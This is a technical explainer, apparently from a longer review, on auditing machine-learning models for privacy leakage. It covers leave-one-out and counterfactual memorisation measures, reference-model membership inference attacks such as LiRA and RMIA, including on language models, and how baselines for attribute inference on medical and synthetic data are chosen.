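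That method never removes anything from the training data, so it is only a substitute for a leave-one-out test. To check it, Tiwari and colleagues retrained a small model without each of 50 passages from Wikipedia. The correlation between their measure and counterfactual memorisation was 0.71, so one accounts for about half of the variation in the other. This is good enough to pick out passages for closer testing, but not to rule out memorisation of a particular person's record.

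*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares counterfactual memorisation with a stricter measure called contextual memorisation. Suppose a model trained without a sentence reaches a loss of 2.0 on it midway through training but finishes at 2.6, while a model trained with the sentence finishes at 2.2. Counterfactual memorisation compares the final losses, 2.2 and 2.6, and shows an effect. Contextual memorisation compares 2.2 with the best loss reached without the sentence, 2.0, and shows none. The stricter measure helps test whether training on the sentence was necessary to predict it well. For a privacy audit the counterfactual measure is better, because an attacker who sees the finished model could still use the gap between 2.2 and 2.6 to guess whether the sentence was in the training data.

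Other recent work aims to use fewer models. *TRAP* (2026) shows that two models trained in the same way after a random split of the data give an unbiased estimate of a text's counterfactual memorisation. The estimate would be right on average over many splits, but it is noisy for any one text and split, so it is weak evidence about an individual.

### Removing a record and replacing it

Some audits remove the target's record to test whether an attacker can tell that the person took part. Others replace it with a different record to test whether an attacker who already knows that the person took part can tell what the record contains. Replacement is the more useful test for a census or a table of all a company's employees, where participation isn't secret.

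Replacing a person's record can change a result twice as much as removing it. Suppose an employer publishes the number of women on its staff minus the number of men. Removing a woman lowers the figure by 1, while replacing her with a man lowers it by 2, because the count of women falls and the count of men rises. If the employer adds just enough noise for differential privacy at ε = 1 under removal, removing one person can change the probability of any published figure by a factor of up to 2.7. Replacing that person with someone of the other sex can change it by a factor of up to 7.4, which corresponds to ε = 2.

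Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of ε for removal implies one of at most 2ε for replacement, with a larger δ. Most software for differentially private training calculates ε for adding or removing a record. *Beyond Membership* tests whether the difference between removal and replacement matters for real models. Its experiments fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on 500 pictures, using 2,500 training runs in each audit. Half of the runs included one specially chosen record, and the other half included a different record in its place. The attack's lower bound on ε exceeded the figure calculated for removal but was consistent with the figure calculated for replacement. The software's figure was correct for membership, but anyone who read it as a limit on attribute inference would have expected too much protection.

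The effect was weaker in models trained from scratch on shopping records. In these models, the attack exceeded the removal figure when the auditor could manipulate the gradient directly, but not when the auditor could change only the raw record.

The result also depends on which record replaces the original. If the auditor swapped the woman for another woman, the employer's figure would barely change, and the audit would miss that the figure reveals her sex. An audit report should therefore name the replacement record or explain how the auditor chose it.

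### One person in two datasets, or many people and one model

The leave-one-out game tests the same person against models trained on two different datasets. Yeom and colleagues defined their advantage measure for a different game, in which the auditor trains a model and then flips a coin to decide whether the attacker judges a record from the training data or a new one from the same population. The two games therefore measure different things, although they report success in the same units.

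*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) sorts membership inference games by what stays fixed from one round to the next.

| What stays fixed | What changes | What the attacker's success measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The dataset, the model and the record tested | Average leakage from the training procedure |
| The trained model | The record tested | Average leakage from this model about its training records |
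| The target | The other records and the training run | Average leakage about this person across datasets |
| The target and the other records | The training run | Leakage about this person in this dataset |

Only the last row measures the leave-one-out effect as defined above. Auditors often keep the model fixed and compare different people instead, because they can then test thousands of people without retraining. But those people may differ in ways unrelated to membership. Suppose a model has memorised nobody, and the auditor tests it on male construction workers from the training data and female ones from outside it. If the model is right about 95% of the men and 20% of the women, the simple attack has an advantage of 0.75. This is the same result as for the woman whose record the model did memorise, even though every leave-one-out effect here is zero.

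*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) frames the problem as one of cause and effect. Each record has two possible outcomes, the attacker's score if the record is in the training data and the score if it is not. The effect of inclusion is the difference between them. A single model can show only one of the two. If the training records were chosen at random, the auditor can still estimate the average effect by comparing members with non-members. If they were chosen some other way, as with the construction workers, the comparison mixes the effect of inclusion with differences between the groups.

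Randomly choosing whose records to include in training lets an auditor estimate the average effect of inclusion, but not the effect for any one person. To find out what a model has revealed about a named patient, a regulator needs models trained with and without that patient's records, or an approximation to them.

### The average and the individual

An average can hide large differences between people, as Azize and Basu show for one of the simplest possible releases, a list of averages. They prove that the exposure of a person's record depends on how far it lies from the population average. For a large release, the best attacker's advantage is approximately

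2Φ(√m / 2) − 1.

Here m is the record's squared distance from the average, in standard deviations, summed over all attributes and divided by the number of people. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result assumes that the attributes are independent and that the attacker knows the population's averages and spreads.

Suppose an agency publishes the averages of 1,000 attributes for 1,000 people. The attacker's advantage is 0.38 for a typical person, who has m = 1. It is 0.20 for a very ordinary person with m = 0.25, and more than three times as high, 0.68, for an unusual person with m = 4.

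Exposure also depends on who else is in the data. The only woman in one sample of construction workers may be one of fifty women in another, where fitting her record takes less memorisation. Audits that keep the target but redraw the other records for each run, as in the third row of the table of games, average over these different samples. Counterfactual memorisation does the same, because each model is trained on a different random subset.

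In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) tested how much this averaging hides. They took 1,000 records from Adult, a table of personal and income data, and used a program called Synthpop to generate synthetic data from them. For each record, they measured the success of a membership attack with two tests. The averaged test drew new datasets around the target record. The specific test kept the actual dataset, swapped the target for another record in half of the runs, and otherwise varied only the program's randomness. They called a record high-risk if the attack ranked a run with the target above a run without it more than 80% of the time. The averaged test missed 94% of the records that the specific test identified as high-risk. For an image classifier trained on 10,000 pictures, it missed 40%.

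The 94% partly reflects the sharp cut-off at 80%, since a record that scores 82% on one test and 78% on the other counts as a miss. The typical difference between the two tests was 7 percentage points, although for some records it reached 26. Even so, an auditor checking whether a particular release is safe for the people in it has little reason to average over datasets that nobody will release. Averaging makes more sense for a developer choosing a training procedure for many future datasets.

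The attacker's knowledge also matters. When Guépin and colleagues gave the attacker all the other records in the dataset, the attack's average ranking success in the specific test rose from 60% to 79%. The same knowledge brought no comparable gain in the averaged test.

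## The cost of retraining for every target

A leave-one-out effect is a difference between two averages over training runs, one with the target in the dataset and one without. Every target is in the full dataset, so the auditor can train one batch of models on it and use that batch for every target. But removing each target gives a different dataset, which needs its own batch of runs. For example, the auditor has to train one batch without the female construction worker and another without her male colleague.

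The number of training runs needed per record depends on how precise the memorisation score has to be. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimate that a score with a standard deviation of σ takes roughly 1/σ² runs. A standard deviation of 0.1 therefore takes about 100 runs, and halving it takes four times as many. At 100 runs per record, a dataset of 50,000 records needs 5 million runs. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, could train a small image classifier in six minutes, and at that speed 5 million consecutive runs would take 57 years.

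Testing only a sample of people reduces the number of models to train, but that number can still be very large. In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) tested 1,000 shopping records and trained 100 models for each, or 100,000 in total. They judged a larger sample infeasible, even though their network had only about 22,500 parameters.

### The leave-one-out attack

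Suri and colleagues ran a four-step attack from the 2021 paper in which Ye and colleagues sorted the membership games.

1. Remove the target's record from the training data and train many reference models on the rest, changing only the randomness of training.
2. Note each model's loss on the target's record.
3. Choose a false positive rate, say 5%, and find the loss that only 5% of these models fall below.
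4. Guess "member" if the released model's loss is lower than that.

To retrain the model without the target record, the attacker has to know every other record in the training data. Ye and colleagues call this assumption "totally acceptable" for a privacy audit but possibly too strong for a real attacker. For attackers without that knowledge, they proposed using the released model to label fresh records from the same population, then training reference models on the labeled records. These models resemble the released one but were almost certainly not trained on the target.

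Knowing the other records can help an attack identify many more members. The leave-one-out attack identified 82% of the members at a false positive rate of about 5% against a network trained on 5,000 shopping records. The substitute identified 18%, and an attack with reference models trained on random samples of the population identified 20%. But when Suri and colleagues ran the leave-one-out attack on similar data at the same false positive rate, it identified only 23% of members. Their network had about 25,000 training records, so each record probably affected the model less, which may explain part of the gap.

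Low false positive rates require training even more models. Carlini and colleagues point out that if an attack's threshold is taken directly from the losses of N models, its false positive rate cannot be set below 1/N. With 100 models, the limit is 1%. Reaching 0.1% would take 1,000 models per target, or a million for 1,000 targets.

### Sharing models among targets

Auditors can avoid most of this retraining by sharing models among targets, as Zhang and colleagues did when they scored documents for counterfactual memorisation. If an auditor trains 200 models, each on a random half of the data, about 100 of them will have trained on any given record and about 100 will not. Testing 1,000 people then takes 200 training runs instead of 100,000, and the same 200 models are enough to test everyone in the dataset.

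Feldman and Zhang had already built an estimator of memorisation scores on this idea. It draws t random subsets, each with m of the n records, trains one model on each, and compares the models trained with a record to those trained without it. If p is the smaller of m/n and 1 − m/n, the average squared error is at most

1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2.

The two fractions reflect the number of models in each group, and the last term covers the small chance that the draw leaves one group too small. The size of the dataset matters only through the ratio m/n, which is why the method scales well.

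Feldman and Zhang put 70% of the records in each subset. They trained 4,000 models for each of two collections of small images and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger collection. The formula limits the typical error to about 0.035 for the small-image collections and 0.049 for ImageNet. For the 200 models trained on halves, it gives a limit of 0.14, which is pessimistic because the ordinary formula for the error of a proportion gives at most 0.07. About 32% of the ImageNet images had an estimated score of 0.3 or more.

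### What the shared models measure

Avoiding retraining for every target has two drawbacks. The estimate averages over different sets of other records, as counterfactual memorisation does, and each training set is smaller than the released model's.

This can change the answer a lot for someone with only a few similar people in the data. In an invented example, the target is a woman in construction, and the full dataset includes two others. Her memorisation score is 0.05 if at least one of them is in the training data and 0.75 if neither is.

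| Share of records in each subset | Chance that both other women are missing | Average score for the target |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.23 |
| 70% | 9% | 0.11 |
| 90% | 1% | 0.06 |
| All records | 0% | 0.05 |

Training each model on half the data makes her look more than four times as exposed as she is. Larger subsets reduce the error, but with 90% of the data in each subset, only about a tenth of the models are trained without her record, so the auditor needs many more models to get a stable estimate. Feldman and Zhang used 70% subsets as a compromise.

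Researchers also dispute how the varying records affect the result. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, want to know how exposed a record would be across datasets drawn afresh from the whole population. Subsets of one fixed pool overlap, so models trained on them vary less than models trained on fresh datasets. The part of the variance that comes from sampling is multiplied by f = 1 − N/N₊, where N is the size of each training set and N₊ is the size of the pool. When each training set is half the pool, f is 0.5.

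Less variation makes the models with and without the target easier to tell apart. Researchers often measure this with the AUC, which for a single target is the chance that an attack gives a higher score to a model trained with the record than to one trained without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If all the variance came from sampling, a true AUC of 0.69 would be measured as 0.76 when the auditor used halves. Jälkö and colleagues found this inflation in experiments on personal records and medical images, and recommend correcting for it.

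The correction suits a developer who wants to know about a training procedure in general, but it goes in the wrong direction for a leave-one-out audit. In that audit the other records do not vary, so f is zero and only the randomness of training remains. Models trained on random halves already vary too much for this purpose, and the extra variation can hide leakage that an attacker who knows the other records could exploit. Consistent with this, Guépin and colleagues found that an attacker's success rose sharply when they gave it those records. Sharing models can therefore overstate a person's exposure because the training sets are smaller and understate it because the other records change, and the auditor usually can't tell which error is larger without some direct retraining.

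### The likelihood-ratio attack

The best-known attack built on shared models is the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, from Carlini and colleagues. They trained 256 reference models for most of their datasets and 64 for ImageNet, and included each record in exactly half of the training sets. For each target, LiRA then works as follows.

1. Take every reference model's confidence p in the correct label and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), because confidences on this scale roughly follow a normal curve.
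2. Fit one normal curve to the models trained with the record and another to the models trained without it.
3. Find where the released model's confidence falls, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.

A high ratio is evidence of membership. Suppose the released model gives the correct label 90% confidence for both construction workers, which is 2.2 on the new scale. In this example, every curve has a standard deviation of 1, and the centres below are invented.

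| Record | Centre with the record | Centre without it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 3.0 (95% confidence) | −1.4 (20%) | about 470 |
| Her male colleague | 3.0 (95%) | 2.8 (94%) | about 0.9 |

An attack based only on the released model's confidence would treat the two workers alike. LiRA flags the woman but provides no evidence either way about the man, because models predict his record with high confidence whether or not they were trained on it.

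LiRA's advantage over guessing from the loss alone is greatest at low false positive rates. On CIFAR-10, LiRA was right 63.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the loss attack. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members, while the loss attack found essentially none. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories, LiRA found 27.6%. LiRA uses normal curves to estimate outcomes too rare to observe directly with 256 models. Training those models takes about 26 hours, at six minutes each.

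Carlini and colleagues also describe an offline version, which uses only models trained without the target and tests whether the released model is unusually confident on the target's record. It found at most 20% fewer members than the online version at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An auditor can train these models before knowing the targets, as long as the training data excludes the targets' records.

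A few hundred models are enough to estimate the average person's exposure, but estimates for a particular person are less reliable. Jälkö and colleagues needed 4,096 models for their benchmark of per-record detection rates. Many audits avoid training that many by pooling everyone's scores and applying one threshold. This gives different people different false positive rates, and in Jälkö and colleagues' tests it overstated the average exposure. Rescaling each person's scores by the average and spread of their scores from models trained without their record brought the average close to the benchmark with only 64 models. An average can still miss the worst cases. They cite work by Aerni and colleagues in which a record was detectable 99.9% of the time at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the average detection rate was 4%.

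*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) argues that LiRA is also overrated. Its precision falls substantially when the model is well protected against overfitting and members are a minority of the people tested. Its ranking of records by score remains informative, though unstable at the very top. This suggests using shared models to draw up a generous shortlist and retraining directly only for the people on it. Training 100 models for each of 50 people would take 5,000 training runs.

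### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence estimates use calculus to predict how a model would change if a record were removed. They need the gradient g, which shows how the loss on that record changes with each parameter, and the Hessian H, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves around the finished model. With n training records, removing one shifts the parameters by approximately

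H⁻¹g / n.

An average is the simplest model for checking this. If the loss is half the squared distance between a woman's height and the published average, the curvature is 1. Terry Gross is two inches shorter than average, so her gradient is 2. With 10,000 women, the formula predicts that removing her raises the average by 2/10,000 of an inch, and the exact answer is 2/9,999. With five women, it predicts 0.4 inches and the exact answer is 0.5, because the approximation is worst when one record has a large effect on the model.

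Suri and colleagues built an inverse-Hessian attack on this idea. Its score combines the model's loss on the target, the size of the estimated shift, and how far that shift lines up with the influence of the remaining training data. It trains no reference models at all. On the shopping records it reached an AUC of 0.791, compared with 0.737 for the leave-one-out attack and 0.767 for LiRA. (AUC here compares members with non-members of the same model.)

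The inverse-Hessian attack can beat the leave-one-out attack, even though it only approximates retraining, because it uses all of the released model's parameters, while the leave-one-out attack uses only the model's loss on the target. In both attacks, the attacker knows the other training records. The best possible attack on a model's loss can do no better than the best possible attack on its parameters, because anyone with the parameters can calculate the loss. The way an attack uses its models also matters. When Suri and colleagues applied LiRA's offline test to leave-one-out models, the AUC was only 0.633. So 0.737 measures the success of one particular attack, and the leave-one-out effect itself may be larger.

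The inverse-Hessian attack beat LiRA on a larger set of shopping records (0.703 to 0.644) and on pictures of clothing (0.594 to 0.578), but lost on handwritten digits (0.542 to 0.568). It also needs the learning rate and other training settings, and it performs much worse if the auditor does not know the other records.

The size of the Hessian is another obstacle. It has one entry for every pair of parameters, which is about 500 million for a network with 22,500 parameters and a billion billion for one with a billion. Suri and colleagues found that a method that never builds the full matrix worked just as well on 10,000 records, though it needs a separate and fairly slow calculation for each record. The theory also assumes that removing the target barely changes the loss or its curvature, which is a more basic worry for privacy. Suri and colleagues expect this assumption to hold unless the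 record is an outlier, and outliers are often the people most at risk.

Retraining only part of a network can fail too. Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on each random subset. This was much faster but failed completely to detect memorised records. They concluded that most memorisation happens in the deeper layers, which had already been trained on every target.

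In a 2023 paper on leave-one-out distinguishability, Ye and colleagues used a Gaussian-process method that replaces retraining with a formula. In their comparison, retraining 50 networks for each of 90 records took 100 hours on a graphics processor, while the formula took 40 minutes. The formula's estimates also tracked the retrained networks more closely than influence estimates did. But the formula needs a matrix with a row and a column for every training record, and it describes an idealised training process. It is good for finding records or designs that deserve a closer look, but evidence about a specific released model still has to come from that model.

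### Reference models for language models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied the reference-model method at a much larger scale than earlier work on text. They trained more than 4,000 models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each on a random half of a collection of up to 100 million web documents. The main experiment used 128 reference models for each model size, and trained each for one pass over its documents, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

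| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA's AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

The attack beat guessing at every model size but never reached an AUC of 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal results across sizes because the amount of training text grew with model size, and they have no firm explanation for the uneven pattern. When they trained every size on the same 8.3 million documents, larger models leaked more. Repetition also increased leakage, with the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters rising from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes through its training data.

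More reference models would not have helped much. Increasing the number from 1 to 8 improved the AUC by 13.3%, but increasing it from 128 to 256 improved it by only 0.2%. Results for individual documents were still unstable. Many had close to a 50% chance of detection, and the guess could change with the random training order. Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were members.

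Together, the 128 reference models at the largest size processed about 2.6 trillion tokens. A model with 100 times as many parameters, trained on 100 times as much text, needs roughly 10,000 times as much computation for a single run. At that scale, even retraining once without any of the targets may take too much computation, and the auditor may have to randomise which records are included in the original training run.

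Some attacks need fewer reference models. The robust membership inference attack, or RMIA, divides the released model's result on the target by the reference models' average, then checks whether this ratio is unusual compared with the ratios for other records from the population. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) runs it with one reference model at a time, where earlier attacks needed hundreds. In tests by Hayes and colleagues, RMIA scored higher than LiRA with four reference models (0.643 to 0.594) but lower with 64 (0.658 to 0.678). *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still describes the need to retrain even one comparable model as the main obstacle to routine audits.

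Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a smaller dataset, takes far less computation to repeat than training from scratch. Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference*, test attacks on models that answer questions about business documents and medical images. Their method freezes a public model of about a billion parameters and trains an add-on of about 10 million parameters. They fine-tune once on records from the same population as the private data, save snapshots of the add-on during training, and fit a normal distribution to the snapshots. Each draw from this distribution gives a "virtual" reference model with almost no extra computation. With a single fine-tuning run, the attack outperformed standard attacks that use reference models.

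The virtual models' average scores agreed closely with those of separately trained models, but the spread of their scores depends on a scale factor that the auditor must set. If the spread is too narrow, ordinary results look like evidence of membership, so an auditor would want at least a few independently trained models to check the spread. The virtual models also share none of the released model's private training records, so a surprising result could come from the target's record or from a near-copy elsewhere in the private data. Only a comparison that keeps the other records in place can distinguish the two.

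## Baselines for guessing a hidden attribute

When a target's inclusion in the data is chosen by a fair coin flip, an attacker who has learned nothing guesses membership correctly half the time. The equivalent success rate for a hidden attribute is less obvious. Anyone who guesses that a construction worker is a man will usually be right, so an auditor has to estimate how often the attacker would have succeeded without the target's records, which is called the non-member baseline. Researchers calculate this baseline in different ways, and whether a release passes an audit can depend on the method used.

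### The warfarin study

One patient may need ten times as much warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, as another, partly because of a gene called VKORC1. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) distinguished three genetic types of VKORC1 and fitted a linear model that predicts a patient's dose from genes, age, height, weight and other background. They trained it on 2,644 patients and held out another 853.

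They then ran the model backwards to guess a patient's VKORC1 type from the patient's dose and background. As in the earlier example with gene variants A and B, the attack favours types for which the model predicts a dose close to the real one, and it gives more weight to types that are common in the population.

| How the attacker guesses the VKORC1 type | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Always name the most common type | 36% |
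| Run the attack on patients outside the training data | about 55% |
| Run the attack on patients in the training data | about 58% |
| Use a model trained to predict the type directly | about 63% |

The attack was 22 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common VKORC1 type. This lead measures what an attacker gains from having the model. Most of it arises because VKORC1 affects how much warfarin a patient needs, so the dose is evidence about the gene even for patients who never joined the study. On the held-out patients, the lead was still about 19 points.

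The remaining 3 points are the attack's extra accuracy on the 2,644 patients whose records had trained the model, or about 79 more correct guesses. Fredrikson and colleagues called this a leak about those patients in particular, and the gap persisted on average when they repeated the test with 100 different data splits. Francis and Wagner call the gap negligible and conclude that the attack did not show a vulnerability. The evidence supports a real but small average effect. It doesn't show whether all of these patients were slightly more exposed or a few were much more exposed.

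The results differed for a second gene, CYP2C9. Guessing its most common type was right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor a model trained to predict the type did better. An auditor who compared the attack only with population frequencies would have found nothing to report, even though the attack was 1.5 percentage points more accurate on members than on held-out patients. Using population frequencies as the baseline can therefore make biology look like leakage for one gene and hide a possible leak for another.

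The baseline also affects how much noise seems necessary. Fredrikson and colleagues trained differentially private versions of the dosing model. At ε = 1, the attack did no better on members than on held-out patients, and its lead over guessing the most common type fell from 22 points to about 5. But the noise also weakened the model's link between gene and dose, which doctors need it to capture. In simulated clinical trials, private models with ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other serious outcomes by up to 26% compared with the standard fixed dose. Counting all 22 points as leakage means treating the link between gene and dose as a privacy problem.

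Kohli and Blumenstock (2024), in *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy*, tested phone records that helped to select recipients of emergency aid in Togo. Even with the noise that differential privacy adds, their score for protection against attribute inference never reached its maximum. They explain that this noise hides identifiable individuals but not the statistical links between attributes.

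### Members and non-members through the same release

Yeom and colleagues formalized the warfarin study's second comparison as the attribute advantage. This is the attack's success rate on members minus its success rate on new people from the same population, using the same model for both groups. For VKORC1, the advantage is about 0.03.

Their analysis shows why an overfitted model may still reveal little about a particular attribute. Take a linear model and a hidden attribute with two equally common values. Switching between the values changes the model's prediction by τ. The model's errors follow a normal curve, with a standard deviation of σ₁ for members and a larger σ₂ for non-members. The attacker picks the value whose prediction is closer to the true outcome, and is wrong only if the error exceeds τ/2 in the wrong direction. With Φ again standing for the cumulative normal distribution,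 the advantage is

Φ(τ / 2σ₁) − Φ(τ / 2σ₂).

The table uses invented errors of σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 1.5, so the model is equally overfitted in every row.

| Effect of the attribute on the prediction (τ) | Success on members | Success on non-members | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54.0% | 52.7% | 0.013 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 74.8% | 0.094 |
| 10 | 100.0% | 99.96% | less than 0.001 |

An attacker can't recover the attribute for anyone if it barely affects the prediction, and can recover it for everyone if its effect is very large. Members are at a noticeable disadvantage only when the effect is between these extremes, so an auditor can't infer attribute leakage from the generalisation gap alone.

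An attacker could inflate this measure by deliberately guessing badly about anyone who looks like a non-member. Yeom and colleagues accept this because such an attacker has already inferred something about membership.

The same comparison works for synthetic data. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso compared how well an attacker did when the target was in the original data and when the target was not. Each round of their test required training a new generator, the program that produces the artificial records. Such tests therefore covered only a few people, typically hand-picked outliers, according to *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (Giomi, Boenisch and colleagues, 2022).

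Giomi and colleagues wanted a faster test that could cover thousands. Their open-source tool, Anonymeter, works as follows for attribute inference.

1. Split the original records into a training set and a control set, which serves as the holdout set. Generate synthetic data from the training set only.
2. For each target in the training set, find the synthetic record that best matches what the attacker knows, and copy its value for the hidden attribute.
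3. Do the same for targets in the control set.
4. For comparison, guess at random among the possible values.

If r₁ is the success rate on the training set and r₀ is the rate on the control set, the privacy risk is

R = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀).

Suppose the attack guesses correctly for 90 of 100 members and 80 of 100 people in the control set. General patterns can explain 80 of the 90 correct guesses about members. A perfect attack would have made 20 more correct guesses than those 80, and this one made 10 more, so R is 10/20, or 0.5.

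Dividing by 1 − r₀ makes R equal to the share of members that a release fully exposes, if the attack does no better on the remaining members than on non-members. If that share is f, the attack's success rate on members is f + (1 − f)r₀, and solving for f gives R. The warfarin gap gives an R of about 0.07, the same value as if the model had fully exposed about 180 of the 2,644 patients and affected nobody else.

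Giomi and colleagues tested the measure by mixing known shares of training records into a release that otherwise contained only records of unrelated people. The estimated risk was roughly zero when the release contained no training records. It rose in proportion to the share of training records, and nearly matched that share once the attacker knew 10 to 20 attributes of each target.

The random guesses in step 4 are used to check the attack itself. An attack that does no better than chance may be badly designed, so Anonymeter treats its result as invalid instead of reporting that the data are safe. On synthetic versions of Adult, the table of personal and income data, between 77% and 86% of the attribute tests passed this check, depending on the generator. Giomi and colleagues also dropped tests in which more than 90% of guesses about the control set were right, because any leakage beyond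 that would have been too small to measure reliably with 2,000 targets.

### Predicting from the original data

Anonymeter's baseline falls when the synthetic data are poor. If a generator distorts the link between trade and sex, the attacker will make worse guesses about construction workers in the control set, even though the real link is unchanged. Francis and Wagner consider such baselines too low. They want to know how well anyone could predict the attribute of a person outside the data, using the best information available about everyone else.

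The auditor removes the target from the original data and fits a baseline predictor to the remaining real records. The predictor never uses the release. It can be any statistical method, and the auditor should choose the one that guesses the hidden attribute best. If the predictor does not overfit, the auditor can remove many targets together and fit it only once.

To compare the attack with this baseline, Francis and Wagner use precision improvement:

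precision improvement = (attack precision − baseline precision) / (1 − baseline precision).

The formula has the same form as Anonymeter's risk. It gives 0.5 whether the attack raises precision from 0.50 to 0.75 or from 0.94 to 0.97. Francis and Wagner measure the baseline only on the people the attack made guesses about, so that both precisions describe the same people.

They tried the baseline on a table of 10,127 bank customers. They removed 3,039 customers, fitted simple models to the other 7,088, and predicted one attribute at a time from all the others. They then repeated the predictions with models fitted to a synthetic version of those 7,088 records. For most attributes, the two baselines were identical or close. But for the balance customers carried on their credit cards, precision was about 0.2 with the synthetic data and 1.0 with the original.

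The score is probably perfect because the attacker in this test also knows each customer's credit limit and unused credit, and the balance is the difference between the two. The synthetic data apparently did not preserve that relationship exactly. If an attack on the release got half of the members' balances right, it would look like a serious leak when measured against 0.2, even though the attacker could have found every balance by subtraction.

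Francis and Wagner are also concerned about needlessly inaccurate releases. If an attack has a precision of 0.2 and the baseline is also 0.2, the data holder learns that the release is safe. If the baseline is instead 1.0, the data holder also learns that a much more accurate release might be safe.

When Francis and Wagner let their baseline predictor skip the customers it was unsure about, it reached a precision of 1.0 for four of the six categorical attributes. They compare this to guessing that a professor has a PhD. By this measure, an attack that was always right about the same customers would not have revealed anything private.

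### Attackers who choose whom to guess about

Attackers can also skip the cases they are unsure about. Narayanan and Shmatikov tried to find 50 people in a set of Netflix film ratings and were highly confident about only two. Averaging the success rate over all 50 would have hidden the exposure of those two people.

Francis therefore gives every guess a confidence score, for both the attack and the baseline, and counts only guesses that score above a threshold. Recall here means the share of targets for whom the attacker makes a guess, right or wrong. Raising the threshold lowers recall and usually raises precision.

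An auditor then needs a way to compare an attack that is 90% precise on 20% of targets with one that is 95% precise on 5%. The usual method is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It gives the same score to an attack that is always right about a tenth of people and to one that guesses about everyone and is right a tenth of the time. The first is a clear threat to privacy and the second is almost certainly not. Francis proposes the precision-recall coefficient instead. With P for precision and R for recall, it is

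PRC = P × (1 − (log₁₀ R / log₁₀ R_min)^α).

R_min is the recall at which precision stops counting, and at or below it the score is simply R. The exponent α sets how long recall can fall before it matters much. With the suggested values of R_min = 0.0001 and α = 3, the formula multiplies precision by these factors:

| Share of targets on whom the attacker guesses | Factor |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
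| 10% | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.88 |
| 0.1% | 0.58 |

The attack with 90% precision scores 0.895 and the one with 95% precision scores 0.917, so the more selective attack counts as slightly more dangerous.

The auditor finds the threshold that gives the attack its highest score and does the same for the baseline. The anonymity loss coefficient is then

(attack score − baseline score) / (1 − baseline score).

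Each side uses its own best threshold, so the two scores may cover different people. Francis defends this by arguing that a real attacker can't check individual answers and knows only how reliable the guesses are on average.

Francis treats a release as safe from an attack if the coefficient is below 0.5, and wants a closer look at anything higher. This threshold is lenient towards attacks that expose only a small share of people. If an attack guesses about one person in 1,000 and is right 96% of the time, against a baseline of 20%, the coefficient is about 0.5. Francis argues that attackers would hardly bother with such poor odds. But in a dataset of a million people, the attack would expose almost a thousand, and a leave-one-out test on any of those might show a large effect. Francis also concedes that there is no evidence to base a threshold on, because there are no known reports of malicious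 attacks on anonymised data.

Francis tested the design on nine tables, including Adult and the bank data. Each table had two releases, one with 80% of its values swapped between people and one with 20% swapped. Francis ran 8,883 attacks on each set of releases, using different combinations of known and hidden attributes, and compared the results with those of an Anonymeter-style audit, in which the attacker guesses about everyone and the baseline comes from the release.

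With 80% of values swapped, both designs rated every attack as safe. With 20% swapped, the two often disagreed. In 25.5% of all attacks, the new design found a possible or serious risk where the older design found the release safe. The reverse happened in 1.5%.

Most of the disagreement comes from selective guessing. Francis also ran a version that kept the original-data baseline but made the attacker guess about everyone. In 17% of all the attacks, the release was rated safe under this version but risky under the full design. Raising the baseline can only lower the measured risk of a given attack, so the result is a good argument for letting attackers abstain but gives little reason to prefer one baseline over the other. Francis describes the older ratings as errors, but judges them by the new measure itself. The planted leaks that Giomi and colleagues used are a more independent check.

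### When the two baselines disagree

In a hypothetical example, an attacker uses a synthetic dataset to guess everyone's political party.

| People under attack | Source of the guess | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The release | 0.6 |
| Held-out people | The same release | 0.3 |
| Held-out people | The original data | 0.7 |

The risk is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or 0.43, with the same-release baseline. With the original-data baseline, it is (0.6 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or −0.33, which means no leakage.

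Suppose the generator copied the real party of 43% of the members into the release and produced nothing useful about the rest. The attacker would be right about all of the 43% and about 30% of the others, for a total of 60%, which matches the table. This release would pass under the original-data baseline, even though it contains the real answers of 43% of the members.

Francis would reply that uncertainty protects these people, because the attacker doesn't know which answers are real. A precision of 60% leaves more doubt about a member than a good statistical model leaves about someone who was never in the data. Francis argues that if the outsider's privacy is intact, so is the member's.

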